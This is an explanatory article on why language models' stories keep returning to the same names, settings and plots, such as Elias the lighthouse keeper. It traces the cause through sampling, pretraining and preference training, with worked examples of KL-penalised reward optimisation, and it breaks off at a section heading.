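# Why a language model's creative writing reflects its training text and the scoring used to develop it

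## How a language model is trained and how it produces a story

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes which words are likely to follow the text so far, adds one of them to the end, and repeats the process. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people often ask them for stories. Without further guidance, the models repeatedly use the same small set of names, settings, jobs and themes. Researchers have begun to look for the reason in the text the models learned from and in the scoring that shaped them afterwards.

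*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) reproduces a typical story, which Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced from the prompt "write a story". It begins "The lighthouse at the edge of the world did not guide ships". The keeper, Elias, has held his post for forty years and climbs 212 steps every night to tend a ball of captured nebula. The prompt mentioned none of this, so the model supplied the lighthouse, the keeper and his name. More than half of the 20,000 stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected from four developers' models include a lighthouse.

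### Drawing a story token by token

Models process text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, which the model then uses to compute the next set of probabilities. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) describes this process as a walk down a branching tree, where each draw follows one branch and rules out the others, along with all the branches that grow from them.

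An invented example shows how much an early choice can affect the rest of a story. Suppose a model is about to name the main character, and the probabilities are 60% for Elias, 30% for Mara and 10% for Dolores. (A real model would spread some probability over thousands of other tokens.) The probability that the model then chooses a lighthouse as the setting is 80% after Elias, 50% after Mara and 10% after Dolores. Out of 100 stories, about 48 will put Elias in a lighthouse, 15 will put Mara there, and one will put Dolores there. Nearly two thirds of the stories will have a lighthouse, and almost half will share both name and place, although no rule in the system requires that combination. In the Gemini story, the place came before the character. "Lighthouse" is the second word, and it makes a keeper a likely character to follow.

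Yang and colleagues measured what they call the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at a given point, in Meta's Llama models. On most tasks it fell as the output got longer, but it rose again when they inserted unexpected material into the text. Without such material, the first few sentences determine much of what follows. Some models also write out their reasoning before the story, and that reasoning becomes part of the context, so a name mentioned there is more likely to appear in the story.

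Whoever runs the model can change how the draw works, usually by setting the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the draw follows the model's probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to total 100%, which turns the 60–30–10 split among Elias, Mara and Dolores into about 78–20–2. A temperature of 2 takes square roots instead, which flattens the split to about 47–33–19. Close to zero, Elias is drawn almost every time. Operators often exclude the least likely tokens as well. Yang and colleagues, for instance, kept only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. Elias and Mara reach 90% between them, so under that setting Dolores would never be drawn.

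None of these settings changes the order of the candidates, which comes from the model's training. A higher temperature makes "Elias" less dominant and a lower one makes it more dominant, but it remains the most likely candidate. The settings may also have little effect, because training a model as an assistant can leave few plausible continuations. In the most extreme cases that Yang and colleagues report, this training reduced the branching factor at the start of an answer from about 12 to 1.2.

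### The training stages

Training adjusts the billions of numbers, called parameters, that the network uses to compute its probabilities. Most companies publish little about how they train their models. The Allen Institute for AI is a useful exception. It released the data, the code and the intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 model for every stage of training (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). A small Olmo model was one of the four that produced the lighthouse stories.

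Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The training program runs a passage through the network, compares the predicted probabilities for the next token with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. Olmo 3's pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens. This process raises the probability of whatever tends to follow a given context in the training text. The Olmo team removed duplicates and repeated some documents based on their quality, so a word can be rarer or more common in the training mix than on the web, where most of the text came from.

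The result is a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably answer requests. Given "Write a story", it may well continue with more homework instructions, since such a sentence often appears in a list of them on a web page. However, Ettinger and colleagues follow the main run with 100 billion tokens of "midtraining", in which they deliberately include instructions with answers and worked reasoning, and then with a shorter stage on long documents. They release the base model after these stages, so it has already been trained on some assistant-style text.

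Everything after that is post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which applies the same next-token procedure to a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers. After SFT, a model is more likely to respond to a request for a story by writing one, and the story is more likely to resemble those in the examples. The set is small enough to use more than once. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data in post-trained models, trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on its SFT examples twice.

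People, or other models, then compare answers to the same request and mark some as better, producing preference data. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on these pairs directly, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Another method uses such comparisons to train a separate reward model, which scores answers in place of a rater. In reinforcement learning (RL), the language model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A program can also provide the score for some tasks, by checking a sum or running a piece of code, but no such program exists for checking whether a story is good.

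Olmo 3 goes through direct preference optimization (DPO) and then reinforcement learning (RL). The RL runs for *WildTrace* used a method that Song (2026) outlines in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt (eight in these runs, sampled at temperature 1.0), and training raises the probability of the answers that score above the group's average. The standard objective also includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from an earlier version of itself.

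The score usually covers the whole story. If a story wins because it is clear and well shaped, training makes all its tokens more likely, including the keeper's name, whether or not any rater cared about the name. Over many comparisons, such accidental effects should partly cancel out, unless the name tends to appear in the kind of story that raters like.

Training of this kind can also reward only what appears in the stories the model generates. Song makes the general point that the way developers obtain candidate answers limits which behaviours the later scoring can affect. With the invented probabilities above, about 43% of groups of eight stories would not contain the name Dolores, and in those groups no score could make the name more likely.

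A score for one answer also doesn't measure repetition across answers. The thousandth lighthouse story scores as high as the first, unless developers add a term that rewards variety, as some experimental methods do. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an openly incomplete list of the questions behind the company's reward signals: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. None of these would detect that the previous user got the same story.

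### Models as a source of training text

Models write some of the example answers used in SFT. OpenAI describes its own examples as ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". Song describes collecting fixed answers from stronger models, which is cheap, and Ettinger and colleagues used synthetic examples for the reasoning version of Olmo 3. A newer model can therefore learn to imitate an older model's habit, even if that habit was never common among human writers. Models also increasingly supply the judgements used in training.

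Elias may have spread through WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations between people and ChatGPT that developers have reused in many training sets. IBM's *Why every AI writes the same story about a lighthouse keeper* (2026) reports that 166 of those conversations feature Elias in the lighthouse style. The article attributes to the Cornell researchers the hypothesis that models trained on WildChat picked up the pattern, and developers then used those models to build newer datasets. "It's like a virus," Hamilton told a reporter. But 166 is a small number of conversations, and a regional news report, *Cornell study finds AI stories repeatedly return to lighthouses and Elias* (2026), correctly notes that the research does not show that WildChat alone is the cause.

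### Why an open request exposes the defaults

"Write a story" and "Tell me a story" are open requests that specify no name, place, genre or theme, so the model's learned probabilities determine these details. If a user instead asks for a comic story about a bus driver in Lagos called Chidi, those words are in the context from the first token and make matching details more likely. According to 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'*, software engineer Daniel May tried "tell me a story" on several chatbots, including Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini, and frequently got similar openings about lighthouses, clockmakers or explorers.

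A single story is weak evidence of a default, because even a model without one has to choose something. Hamilton and Mimno therefore sent each of five wordings of the request to each model 1,000 times. If every request starts a fresh conversation, the model has no record of the stories it has already produced, and the share of stories with an Elias in them is an estimate of how probable an Elias story is. This independence also explains how a default can go unnoticed for so long, since thousands of people can each receive a story about the keeper once and find him new.

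Even an open request gives the model some direction. It is in English, it asks for a story rather than a joke or a novel, and a chat product may add instructions that the user does not see. A default found through one product in one language may not hold in other products or languages.

### Four claims to test

Four claims might explain why a language model assigns high probabilities to Elias and the lighthouse, and more than one of them could be true.

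The simplest explanation is copying, meaning that a model's defaults are whatever is common in its training text. If so, keepers and lighthouses should be frequent in the fiction the model learned from, and the base model should already tend to produce them before any post-training. The frequency that matters for a chatbot's writing has to be measured in short pieces that follow a request for a story, because a name could be common there even if it is rare in novels.

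Amplification attributes an element's frequency mainly to the scoring. On this account, the element need only appear occasionally after pretraining. Preference training or RL then makes it far more likely, because raters or reward models favour stories that contain it, or some other quality that tends to come with it. If so, the element should become more frequent as the model passes through the scored stages, and scorers should prefer stories that have it to similar stories that do not. Hamilton and Mimno suggest one version, in which post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content and leaves the lighthouse as the safest thing to write about. They present this as speculation and leave it to future work, but IBM repeats it as an established fact.

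According to the inheritance claim, models pick up the elements from model-written training data. If so, models trained on the same model-written data should share defaults, the elements should be more frequent in the model-written examples than in the human-written ones, and a model retrained without the model-written examples should produce fewer of the elements. Similar defaults in different companies' models would fit this claim, but they would also fit copying, because the companies use much of the same web text.

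Finally, the stages may interact. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a case, though it concerns figures of speech in chat answers, not fiction, and relies on data that outsiders cannot check. ChatGPT had started to mention goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to answers containing those words in 76.2% of the datasets it examined. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. During training, the habit also grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers produced without the Nerdy instructions, and OpenAI later found many goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for its next model, GPT‑5.5. The loop involved both amplification by the reward and inheritance from the SFT data, so someone who examined only one would have missed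 the other.

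## What models write when the request leaves everything open

Hamilton and Mimno generated their 20,000 stories with four models, 5,000 from each: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo. They chose small, cheap models so that they could afford that many stories. They report that larger models from the same families behave similarly, but give no figures for them.

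Hamilton and Mimno had another model list the first names, settings and jobs in every story. They kept the 663 words that at least two of the four models had used, then looked for the smallest set that covered most of the stories. This gave 11 words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the jobs keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor, and one place, the lighthouse. At least one of them appears in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" is in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1%, Elias in 26.5%, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. Each of the other jobs is in fewer than 7%. Another 50 words, among them Marcus, Clara, "village" and "attic", bring the coverage to 98%.

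The 88.3% figure may overstate how similar the stories are, because Hamilton and Mimno chose the 11 words for being common in these same stories. The 11 most common names, jobs and places in any collection of fiction would appear in a fair share of its stories. But the choice of words doesn't affect how often the models wrote about a lighthouse, which appears in half the stories.

Some press coverage got a different number wrong. According to Gizmodo's *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named ‘Elias Thorne’?*, Elias the lighthouse keeper "showed up in two-thirds of all stories generated". That is impossible, since barely a quarter of the stories contain an Elias. The paper's 66.6% figure covers stories in which "lighthouse", "Elias" and "keeper" appear "in some combination". The three words' separate shares add up to 125.8%, so at most 62.9% of the stories could contain at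 least two of them. The 66.6% must therefore include stories with only one, such as a story about an Elias who repairs clocks.

Averages over four models also hide how much the models differ. The table gives the rates Hamilton and Mimno report, in occurrences per million words. The rates include every repetition within a story, so they are not percentages of stories.

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini | Olmo 7B |
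|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| keeper | 4,185 | 1,777 | 899 | 714 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

Lighthouses appear in stories by Claude, Gemini, GPT and Olmo, but the models tend to use different character names. Elias the lighthouse keeper appears mostly in Gemini's stories. GPT often names characters Mara, and Olmo often names them Elara. Claude's stories mention lighthouses the most, and 56% of them are titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret", but almost nobody in them is called Elias.

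### Names that depend on the role and on each other

A more specific request can produce less variety. In an informal test, Voss, in *AI Names*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to name a character in a novel, 100 times for each of several roles. For "a software developer", it answered Marcus Chen all 100 times. Every "woman living in York, UK" was named Eleanor, though with 15 different surnames. For "the protagonist", with no job or home town given, the most common answer was Mara Chen, which appeared only 11 times. Voss used a single wording per role and asked for a name without a story, so the percentages may not carry over to fiction.

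Models can also repeat names in sets. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, asked nine versions of Claude, ten of GPT and one of Gemini for fictional people, mostly experts, singly and in pairs. When asked for a pair, the May 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4 produced Elena Vasquez in 60% of its answers, Marcus Chen in 30%, and both together in 23%. Gemini 2.5 Flash put Aris Thorne with Lena Petrova in 37% of its pairs, and used Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers when asked for one person. GPT's recurring name, Elara Voss, appeared in at most 23% of answers and was not regularly paired with any other name.

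Two common names will sometimes appear together by chance. If Sonnet 4 had drawn the two names independently, both would appear in 18% of its answers (30% of 60%), which is not far below the observed 23%. The evidence for a link between the names is stronger across all nine Claude versions, where the published percentages correspond to about 26 answers with both names and independent draws would give about 13. Some of that excess may come from the prompts, if certain professions suit both names. But having the name Elena Vasquez in the text may also make Marcus Chen more likely, as the name Elias did with the lighthouse in the earlier invented example.

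The couple has become rare in newer versions of Claude. Both names appeared in 10% of the pairs from Sonnet 4.5 and in none from Sonnet 4.6. When the request was for one person, Elena Vasquez appeared in 66% of answers from Sonnet 4 and 6% from Sonnet 4.6. The decline was uneven, and Opus 4.5 still used the name in 30% of answers after Sonnet 4.5 had dropped to 6%. Each percentage comes from only 30 prompts, so a single answer changes it by more than three points, and a true rate of about 10% could still produce a result of zero.

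Brzozowski and Chung conclude from the falling numbers that Anthropic actively suppressed the names when it released new models, but they have no evidence of what Anthropic changed. New training data could have had the same effect even if nobody was targeting the name Elena Vasquez. An earlier favourite, Elena Rodriguez, also disappeared during 2025, and another name with Elena in it replaced it.

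### The same plot in different words

Language models can repeat plot details as well as character names like Elias. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 the first part of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns his back. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembles that ending. The policeman tells the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 of the 100 mention a bakery as a landmark.

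Xu and colleagues then built a measure of how often a plot element recurs. They divide a story into segments of 30 or 50 words, cut it off after each segment in turn, and have a model write 20 new continuations from every cut. GPT-4 checks whether a continuation contains an event similar to the one in the original segment, ignoring names and small details. For segment *i* and a cut after segment *j*, let *p(i,j)* be the share of the 20 continuations that contain such an event. The segment's score is a weighted average over all the earlier cuts:

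score(*i*) = Σ 0.9^*j* × (−log *p(i,j)*) ÷ Σ 0.9^*j*

The logarithm makes rare events count for more. The value of −log *p* is about 0.7 for an event that recurs in 10 of 20 continuations and about 3 for an event that recurs in only 1. The factor 0.9^*j* gives the early cuts more weight, because an event that the model reproduces from the opening alone is more predictable than one that recurs only when the story has almost reached it.

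On 100 prompts, half from an online writing forum and half from summaries of television episodes, the human stories scored significantly higher than those by GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3. Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4 write the continuations for some of Llama 3's stories, which should have raised the scores sharply if the two models used different plots. The scores rose by only 0.6 points on one set of prompts and 1.6 on the other, while the gap between the human stories and Llama 3's was more than 6 points. The two models therefore share much of their plot material.

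The comparison with human writers is less reliable. Xu and colleagues compare every story only with continuations by a model, not with ones by other people. A human story could therefore score highly for an event that most people would have written but GPT-4 would not.

In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) also compared human stories with each other. They took 44 prompts from the same writing forum, with human stories of 200 to 300 words. They used only stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, which left people little time to read and imitate. Ten models then wrote two stories for each prompt. In each test, a judge compares three stories written for the same prompt and picks which of two candidates has a narrative closer to that of the third, the reference.

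For all 53,240 such triplets, GPT-5 broke each story down into its themes, actions and outcome, and a program compared these to pick the candidate more similar to the reference. When the reference and one candidate came from the same model, the program picked that candidate 80% to 90% of the time for most models. When the reference and one candidate were written by people, it picked the human candidate only 30.8% of the time, which means a person's story usually had more in common with a model's story than with another person's.

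Human judges read 100 of the triplets and agreed with the program about 82% of the time. Eleven of those triplets had a human reference with one human and one model candidate, and on these the judges preferred the model's story in 73% of their decisions. The sample is small, but the result is in the same direction as the program's.

Thennal D K and Hatzel interpret this as convergence on an average story. If each story were a point on a map, the human stories would be scattered widely and the large commercial models' stories would lie close together near the middle. Two human stories at opposite edges would then both be closer to the models' stories than to each other.

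Models also give similar answers to other kinds of open request. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 requests based on real ChatGPT conversations, including requests for slogans, product descriptions and figures of speech. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together for texts with similar meanings. For 79% of the pairings of a model with a request, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

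These numbers are less dramatic than they sound. Random pairs of answers to different requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues warn that this range gives only a sense of the scale. Two people's descriptions of the same phone case would surely score well above 0.2, and the comparison includes no human answers to show how far above. The paper's example of "Write a metaphor about time", which leaves the image entirely open, is harder to dismiss. The 1,250 answers formed two visible groups, a larger one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver.

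### Homecomings, acceptance and stated morals

Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, generated 11,800 stories with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, 50 for each of 236 countries, using prompts such as "a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". In the typical American story, a woman returns from the big city to her small home town, where people are leaving or a developer wants to demolish the old buildings. She organises a community event, the town revives, and she decides to stay. In the Norwegian stories the heroine often meets forest spirits first, and in a Ghanaian one the festival teaches young people the traditional dances, but the plot hardly changes. The stories have almost no romance and only small conflicts, and their most frequent word is "heart".

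Rettberg and Wigers read the stories from a few countries closely and sampled many others. They found little new after the first ten from any country, but do not report how many stories follow the homecoming plot. The article appeared before peer review, and the model is now old. The prompt may also have contributed, because a request for a Norwegian story, unlike "write a story", suggests folklore and tradition.

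In *StoryScope*, a larger study of newer models, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in endings. They used a model to infer a writing prompt from each of 10,272 human-written short stories, then gave the prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The conflict ended in inner understanding or acceptance in 47% of the models' stories and 27% of the human ones. A narrator explained the theme in 77% of the models' stories and 52% of the human ones. The models' stories also more often lacked subplots (79% against 57%) and less often had a morally ambivalent protagonist (38% against 59%).

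These prompts already contained a premise, so the models didn't have to supply a default setting such as a lighthouse. Their stories still tended to end in acceptance and explain the point, which suggests that this habit doesn't depend on the default setting. One complication is that Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five models that wrote the stories, also classified them, though its answers agreed well with those of human checkers on a sample of 240.

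Russell and colleagues disagree with Thennal D K and Hatzel about where the models' stories lie relative to human ones. In their data, the human stories vary more widely but also occupy a region of their own, and the models' stories don't simply fall in the middle of it. The two studies measured different things. Thennal D K and Hatzel compared the overall narratives of very short forum pieces, while Russell and colleagues compared hundreds of narrative features in stories of about 5,000 words. Russell and colleagues also looked specifically for features that separate one source from another, which made them likely to find a gap.

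The mood can also be flatter than the premise calls for. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) illustrates this with one example, in which a painter wakes after a painted room has seemed to cross into ordinary life. The paper classes 49.4% of the human continuation as emotionally charged, compared with 17.0% of a post-trained model's continuation, in which the painter gets up and feels "strangely refreshed".

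Not all model-written stories end tidily. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026), a study of character types, found that 41% of the characters in model-written science fiction and fantasy still had unresolved questions around them at the end. Genre evidently changes how models end stories by default, and an average over all genres will not show that.

### A million poems

Rare choices are easy to miss in a small sample. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, collected 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics and used various models to word the requests, so that no single phrasing would dominate. Each request set the form and topic, so any pattern that recurs across the poems does so despite those instructions. For a haiku about incarceration, an Olmo model began with "Cold stone walls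 confine" and a Llama model with "Cold steel walls confine".

Every one of the 16 models used "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The word also appears in 84% of Hamilton and Mimno's stories, possibly partly because of the lighthouses in them. Human poets often use the word too, so the percentage alone does not prove a default, but it is striking across 248 topics. Other frequent words and phrases are specific to one model family. Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, depending on the model's size, while no other model exceeded 2%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66% of its poems. Mistral's Ministral models opened 16.8% of their poems with the words "in twilight's hush".

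Models also reuse a small share of their rhymes heavily. Matthews and Hamilton found that the most common 1% of distinct rhyming word pairs in each model's poems made up between 30.7% and 49.8% of all occurrences, compared with 11.87% in a collection of 1,442 human poems. They point out that the human collection is far smaller, has a different balance of forms and topics, and consists of published work.

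The difference in collection size probably exaggerates the gap. Most rhyme pairs in a small collection occur only once or twice, so the top 1% of pairs can't make up a large share of the rhymes. Common pairs can recur many more times in tens of thousands of poems by one model. A fairer comparison would draw 1,442 poems from each model, with the same mix of forms and topics as the human set.

The same data contain a long tail of rare words and rhymes. Even the model with the smallest range rhymed 3,794 different words, and the one with the largest rhymed 6,929. Matthews and Hamilton usefully observe that the models can still make rare choices after training but seldom do, though calling them lazy suggests a motive that a program need not have. The models don't lack the vocabulary, so an explanation of their defaults has to account for how the probabilities are distributed.

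### Shared habits, family habits and their causes

Stories by models from different developers share the lighthouse, the word "light" and many plot events, and they tend to end in acceptance and explain their theme. They differ more in names, recurring words and some features of storytelling. Russell and colleagues found that Claude's stories escalate least and often close quietly with an epilogue. Gossip moves the plot in 64% of GPT's stories, a higher share than for any other source, and 88% of Gemini's stories have bleak, oppressive settings. A classifier that used only narrative features, not style, identified a story's source among the five models and the human authors 68% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

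The samples don't establish that the shared habits come from shared training text and the family habits from each company's own post-training. Companies may also use similar raters, similar instructions and the same model-written examples, any of which could produce a shared habit after pretraining. A family habit could also start from a trivial difference. Suppose that after pretraining, one model is slightly more likely to name a hero Elias than Mara, and another slightly prefers Mara. If post-training then strengthens whichever name is more likely, the two models end up with different heroes, even though their developers did nothing different. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may be similar because of shared data or contamination by model-written text, but say they cannot tell because the companies keep their training details private.

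The stories alone cannot show why Olmo uses the name Elara so often. Elara was the recurring name in Brzozowski and Chung's tests of GPT, but in Hamilton and Mimno's stories it is about 60 times as frequent in Olmo as in GPT-5.4 Mini. Olmo might have learned the name from text that older GPT models wrote, and kept using it after newer GPT models had lost the habit. The contrast might instead come from the studies' different requests and GPT versions. Testing the first explanation would require searching Olmo's training data for Elara.

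The finished stories also don't show when a habit arose, because all the models in Hamilton and Mimno's sample had already been through post-training. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories, but the rate could have been 50% after pretraining, or 1% before post-training raised it.

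## What the mathematics of training predicts

A trait in a model's writing could come from either the training text or the scoring, because the training stages optimise different things. Pretraining minimises an error, and reward-based training maximises a score. In both cases one can calculate the probabilities a model would have if the training succeeded completely. No real run gets that far, but the calculation shows which way each stage shifts the probabilities and what determines the size of the shift.

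### Pretraining and frequencies

The error in pretraining, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The average loss for a context is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. Suppose a context occurs 100 times, followed by Elias 30 times and Mara 70 times. A model that gives Elias a probability of 30% and Mara 70% has an average loss of 0.61. If it gives Elias 50%, the loss is 0.69, and at 90% the loss rises to 1.64, because Mara is usually the next word but has a probability of only 10%. If it gives Mara 100%, the loss is infinite, because Elias has a probability of zero but occurs 30 times.

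*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes this kind of training as minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the training text and the model. The KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. A perfectly fitted base model, sampled at a temperature of 1, would therefore vary exactly as much as its training text does in the same context. It would set half its stories in a lighthouse only if about half the passages that follow a request for a story in the training text were set in one.

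Real models fit their training text imperfectly. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) work out how much repetition an imperfect fit could cause. They measure repetition by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same request are the same. If a model chooses among three names with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the collision probability is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46%. They prove that the model's collision probability differs from that of the text by at most the square root of the KL divergence between the model's probabilities and the text's. If the divergence for the choice of a name is 0.01, the two collision probabilities differ by at most 10 percentage points.

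The guarantee is much weaker for whole stories because the divergence adds up over the tokens. An average of 0.002 per token adds up to 1 over a 500-token story. At that total, the limit is 100 percentage points, so the guarantee rules out nothing.

SFT uses the same loss, so it also pulls the model towards the frequencies in its examples. If a fifth of the example stories have a hero called Elias, a model that fits them perfectly will use that name 20% of the time, whoever or whatever wrote the examples. But the examples are few, and a small sample is usually more uneven than its source. For example, five equally common names have a collision probability of 20%. A model that exactly fits a random sample of ten stories with those names will have a collision probability of 28% on average, because some names will usually appear in the sample more often than others.

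An imperfect fit can also make a model too varied, for instance when it starts with a wider spread than the examples and is trained on too few of them to narrow it. Skobelev and colleagues found errors in both directions. They fine-tuned four small chat models on people's answers to social surveys. Three of the four began with typical collision probabilities between 1.6 and 2.9 times the human level, and with enough examples all four came close to the human level. On human solutions to programming problems, the models started between 0.74 and 1.64 times the human level and moved towards it from both sides. Surveys and programs are very different from fiction, but the results count against the idea that next-token training by itself makes a model repetitive.

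### Reward with a penalty for change

If reward training maximises only the average score, the best strategy is to produce the highest-scoring answer every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. An accurate reward model scores the more popular answer slightly higher, and a language model that fully maximises that score never gives the other one. Korbak and colleagues note that this happens even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly.

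The KL penalty is meant to prevent this. With the penalty, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(p, p_ref)

Here p stands for the probabilities of the model in training and p_ref for those of the reference model, usually the model as it stood after SFT. The number β sets the price of moving away from the reference. The probabilities that maximise this expression are

p_opt(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

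where y is a complete answer, such as a story, r(y) is its reward, and exp is the exponential function. Z is the sum of p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 100%.

The KL divergence is the average of log p(y) − log p_ref(y) over the answers that the new model produces, so the expression is the average of r(y) − β log p(y) + β log p_ref(y). Collecting the logarithms turns this into −β times the average of log[p(y)/p_opt(y)], plus the constant β log Z. That average is the KL divergence between p and p_opt, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The expression is therefore largest when p equals p_opt.

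*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) bases DPO on this result. DPO's objective has the same optimum as RL with a KL penalty, so the formula applies to both.

Z cancels when one compares two answers, so a reward advantage of d multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by exp(d/β). With β = 0.1, an advantage of 0.3 multiplies them by exp(3), or about 20. Suppose stories about a keeper called Elias make up 1% of the reference model's output and all score 0.3 higher than the rest. Their odds rise from 1:99 to about 20:99, and their share from 1% to about 17%. The result depends heavily on β. With β = 1, the same advantage would raise the share to only 1.3%, and with β = 0.03, to more than 99%.

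An advantage of 0.3 can reflect a mild preference. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two scores determines how often raters choose one answer over the other. With a difference of 0.3, they choose the higher-scoring answer 57% of the time. If the two answers were equally likely before training, training to the optimum with β = 0.1 makes the higher-scoring one 20 times as likely as the other.

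Training can make a name more common even if the scorer doesn't reward the name. Suppose the scorer ignores names but adds 0.3 for a clear plot, which half of the stories with the name Elias have, compared with a tenth of the others. With β = 0.1, training then raises the share of stories with that name from 1% to about 3.5%. An audit that replaced the name in finished stories and scored them again would show no change in score, even though the scoring had made the name more common.

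### A preference for the predictable

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a more specific cause of mode collapse. (The title refers to a prompt they devised, which asks the model for several answers with their probabilities.) They cite psychological research in which people liked things more after repeated exposure and judged easily read text to be truer and better. Raters who compare two equally good answers may therefore choose the more predictable one. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and model the reward as

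r(y) = r_true(y) + α × log p_ref(y)

where r_true(y) is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. They use the probability that a base model gives to a text as a measure of how typical the text is. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

p_opt(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The exponent arises because exp(α × log p_ref(y)/β) equals p_ref(y) to the power α/β, and the formula already contains p_ref(y) once. If several answers are equally good, the quality term is the same for all of them and drops out. The formula then raises their probabilities to the power γ and rescales them, as sampling at a temperature of 1/γ does. Unlike a temperature setting, which is easy to reset, this change is in the model's parameters.

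The table applies the formulas to five invented names, for a model that must answer with only a name. The middle column assumes all five are equally good and γ = 6.7. The last column assumes no typicality bias but gives Dolores a reward advantage of 0.3, with β = 0.1.

| Name | Before scoring | With typicality bias | With a reward advantage for Dolores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 30% | 73% | 10% |
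| Mara | 25% | 21.5% | 9% |
| Clara | 20% | 5% | 7% |
| Marcus | 15% | 0.7% | 5% |
| Dolores | 10% | 0.05% | 69% |

Typicality bias makes the most common name even more common and almost eliminates the rarest, while a reward advantage can make the rarest name the most common. Both lead to similar levels of repetition: two answers would match 22.5% of the time before scoring, 58% after typicality bias and 50% after the reward advantage for Dolores. Someone who only counted repeated names in the finished model's output could not tell whether typicality bias or a reward advantage had caused the repetition.

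Whole stories complicate this because the exponent applies to the probability of each complete text. Suppose Mara appears in 30 possible stories with a probability of 1% each, and Elias in two stories with a probability of 10% each. Mara's total is 30% and Elias's is 20%. If γ is 2, squaring the probabilities gives Mara's stories a total weight of 30 × 0.0001 = 0.003 and Elias's 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, so Elias becomes nearly seven times as likely as Mara. The same can happen with the far smaller probabilities of real stories. Typicality bias could therefore favour a name that belongs to a fixed formula, such as a story about a lighthouse keeper, over a more common name that occurs in many different plots.

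### How strong the bias is

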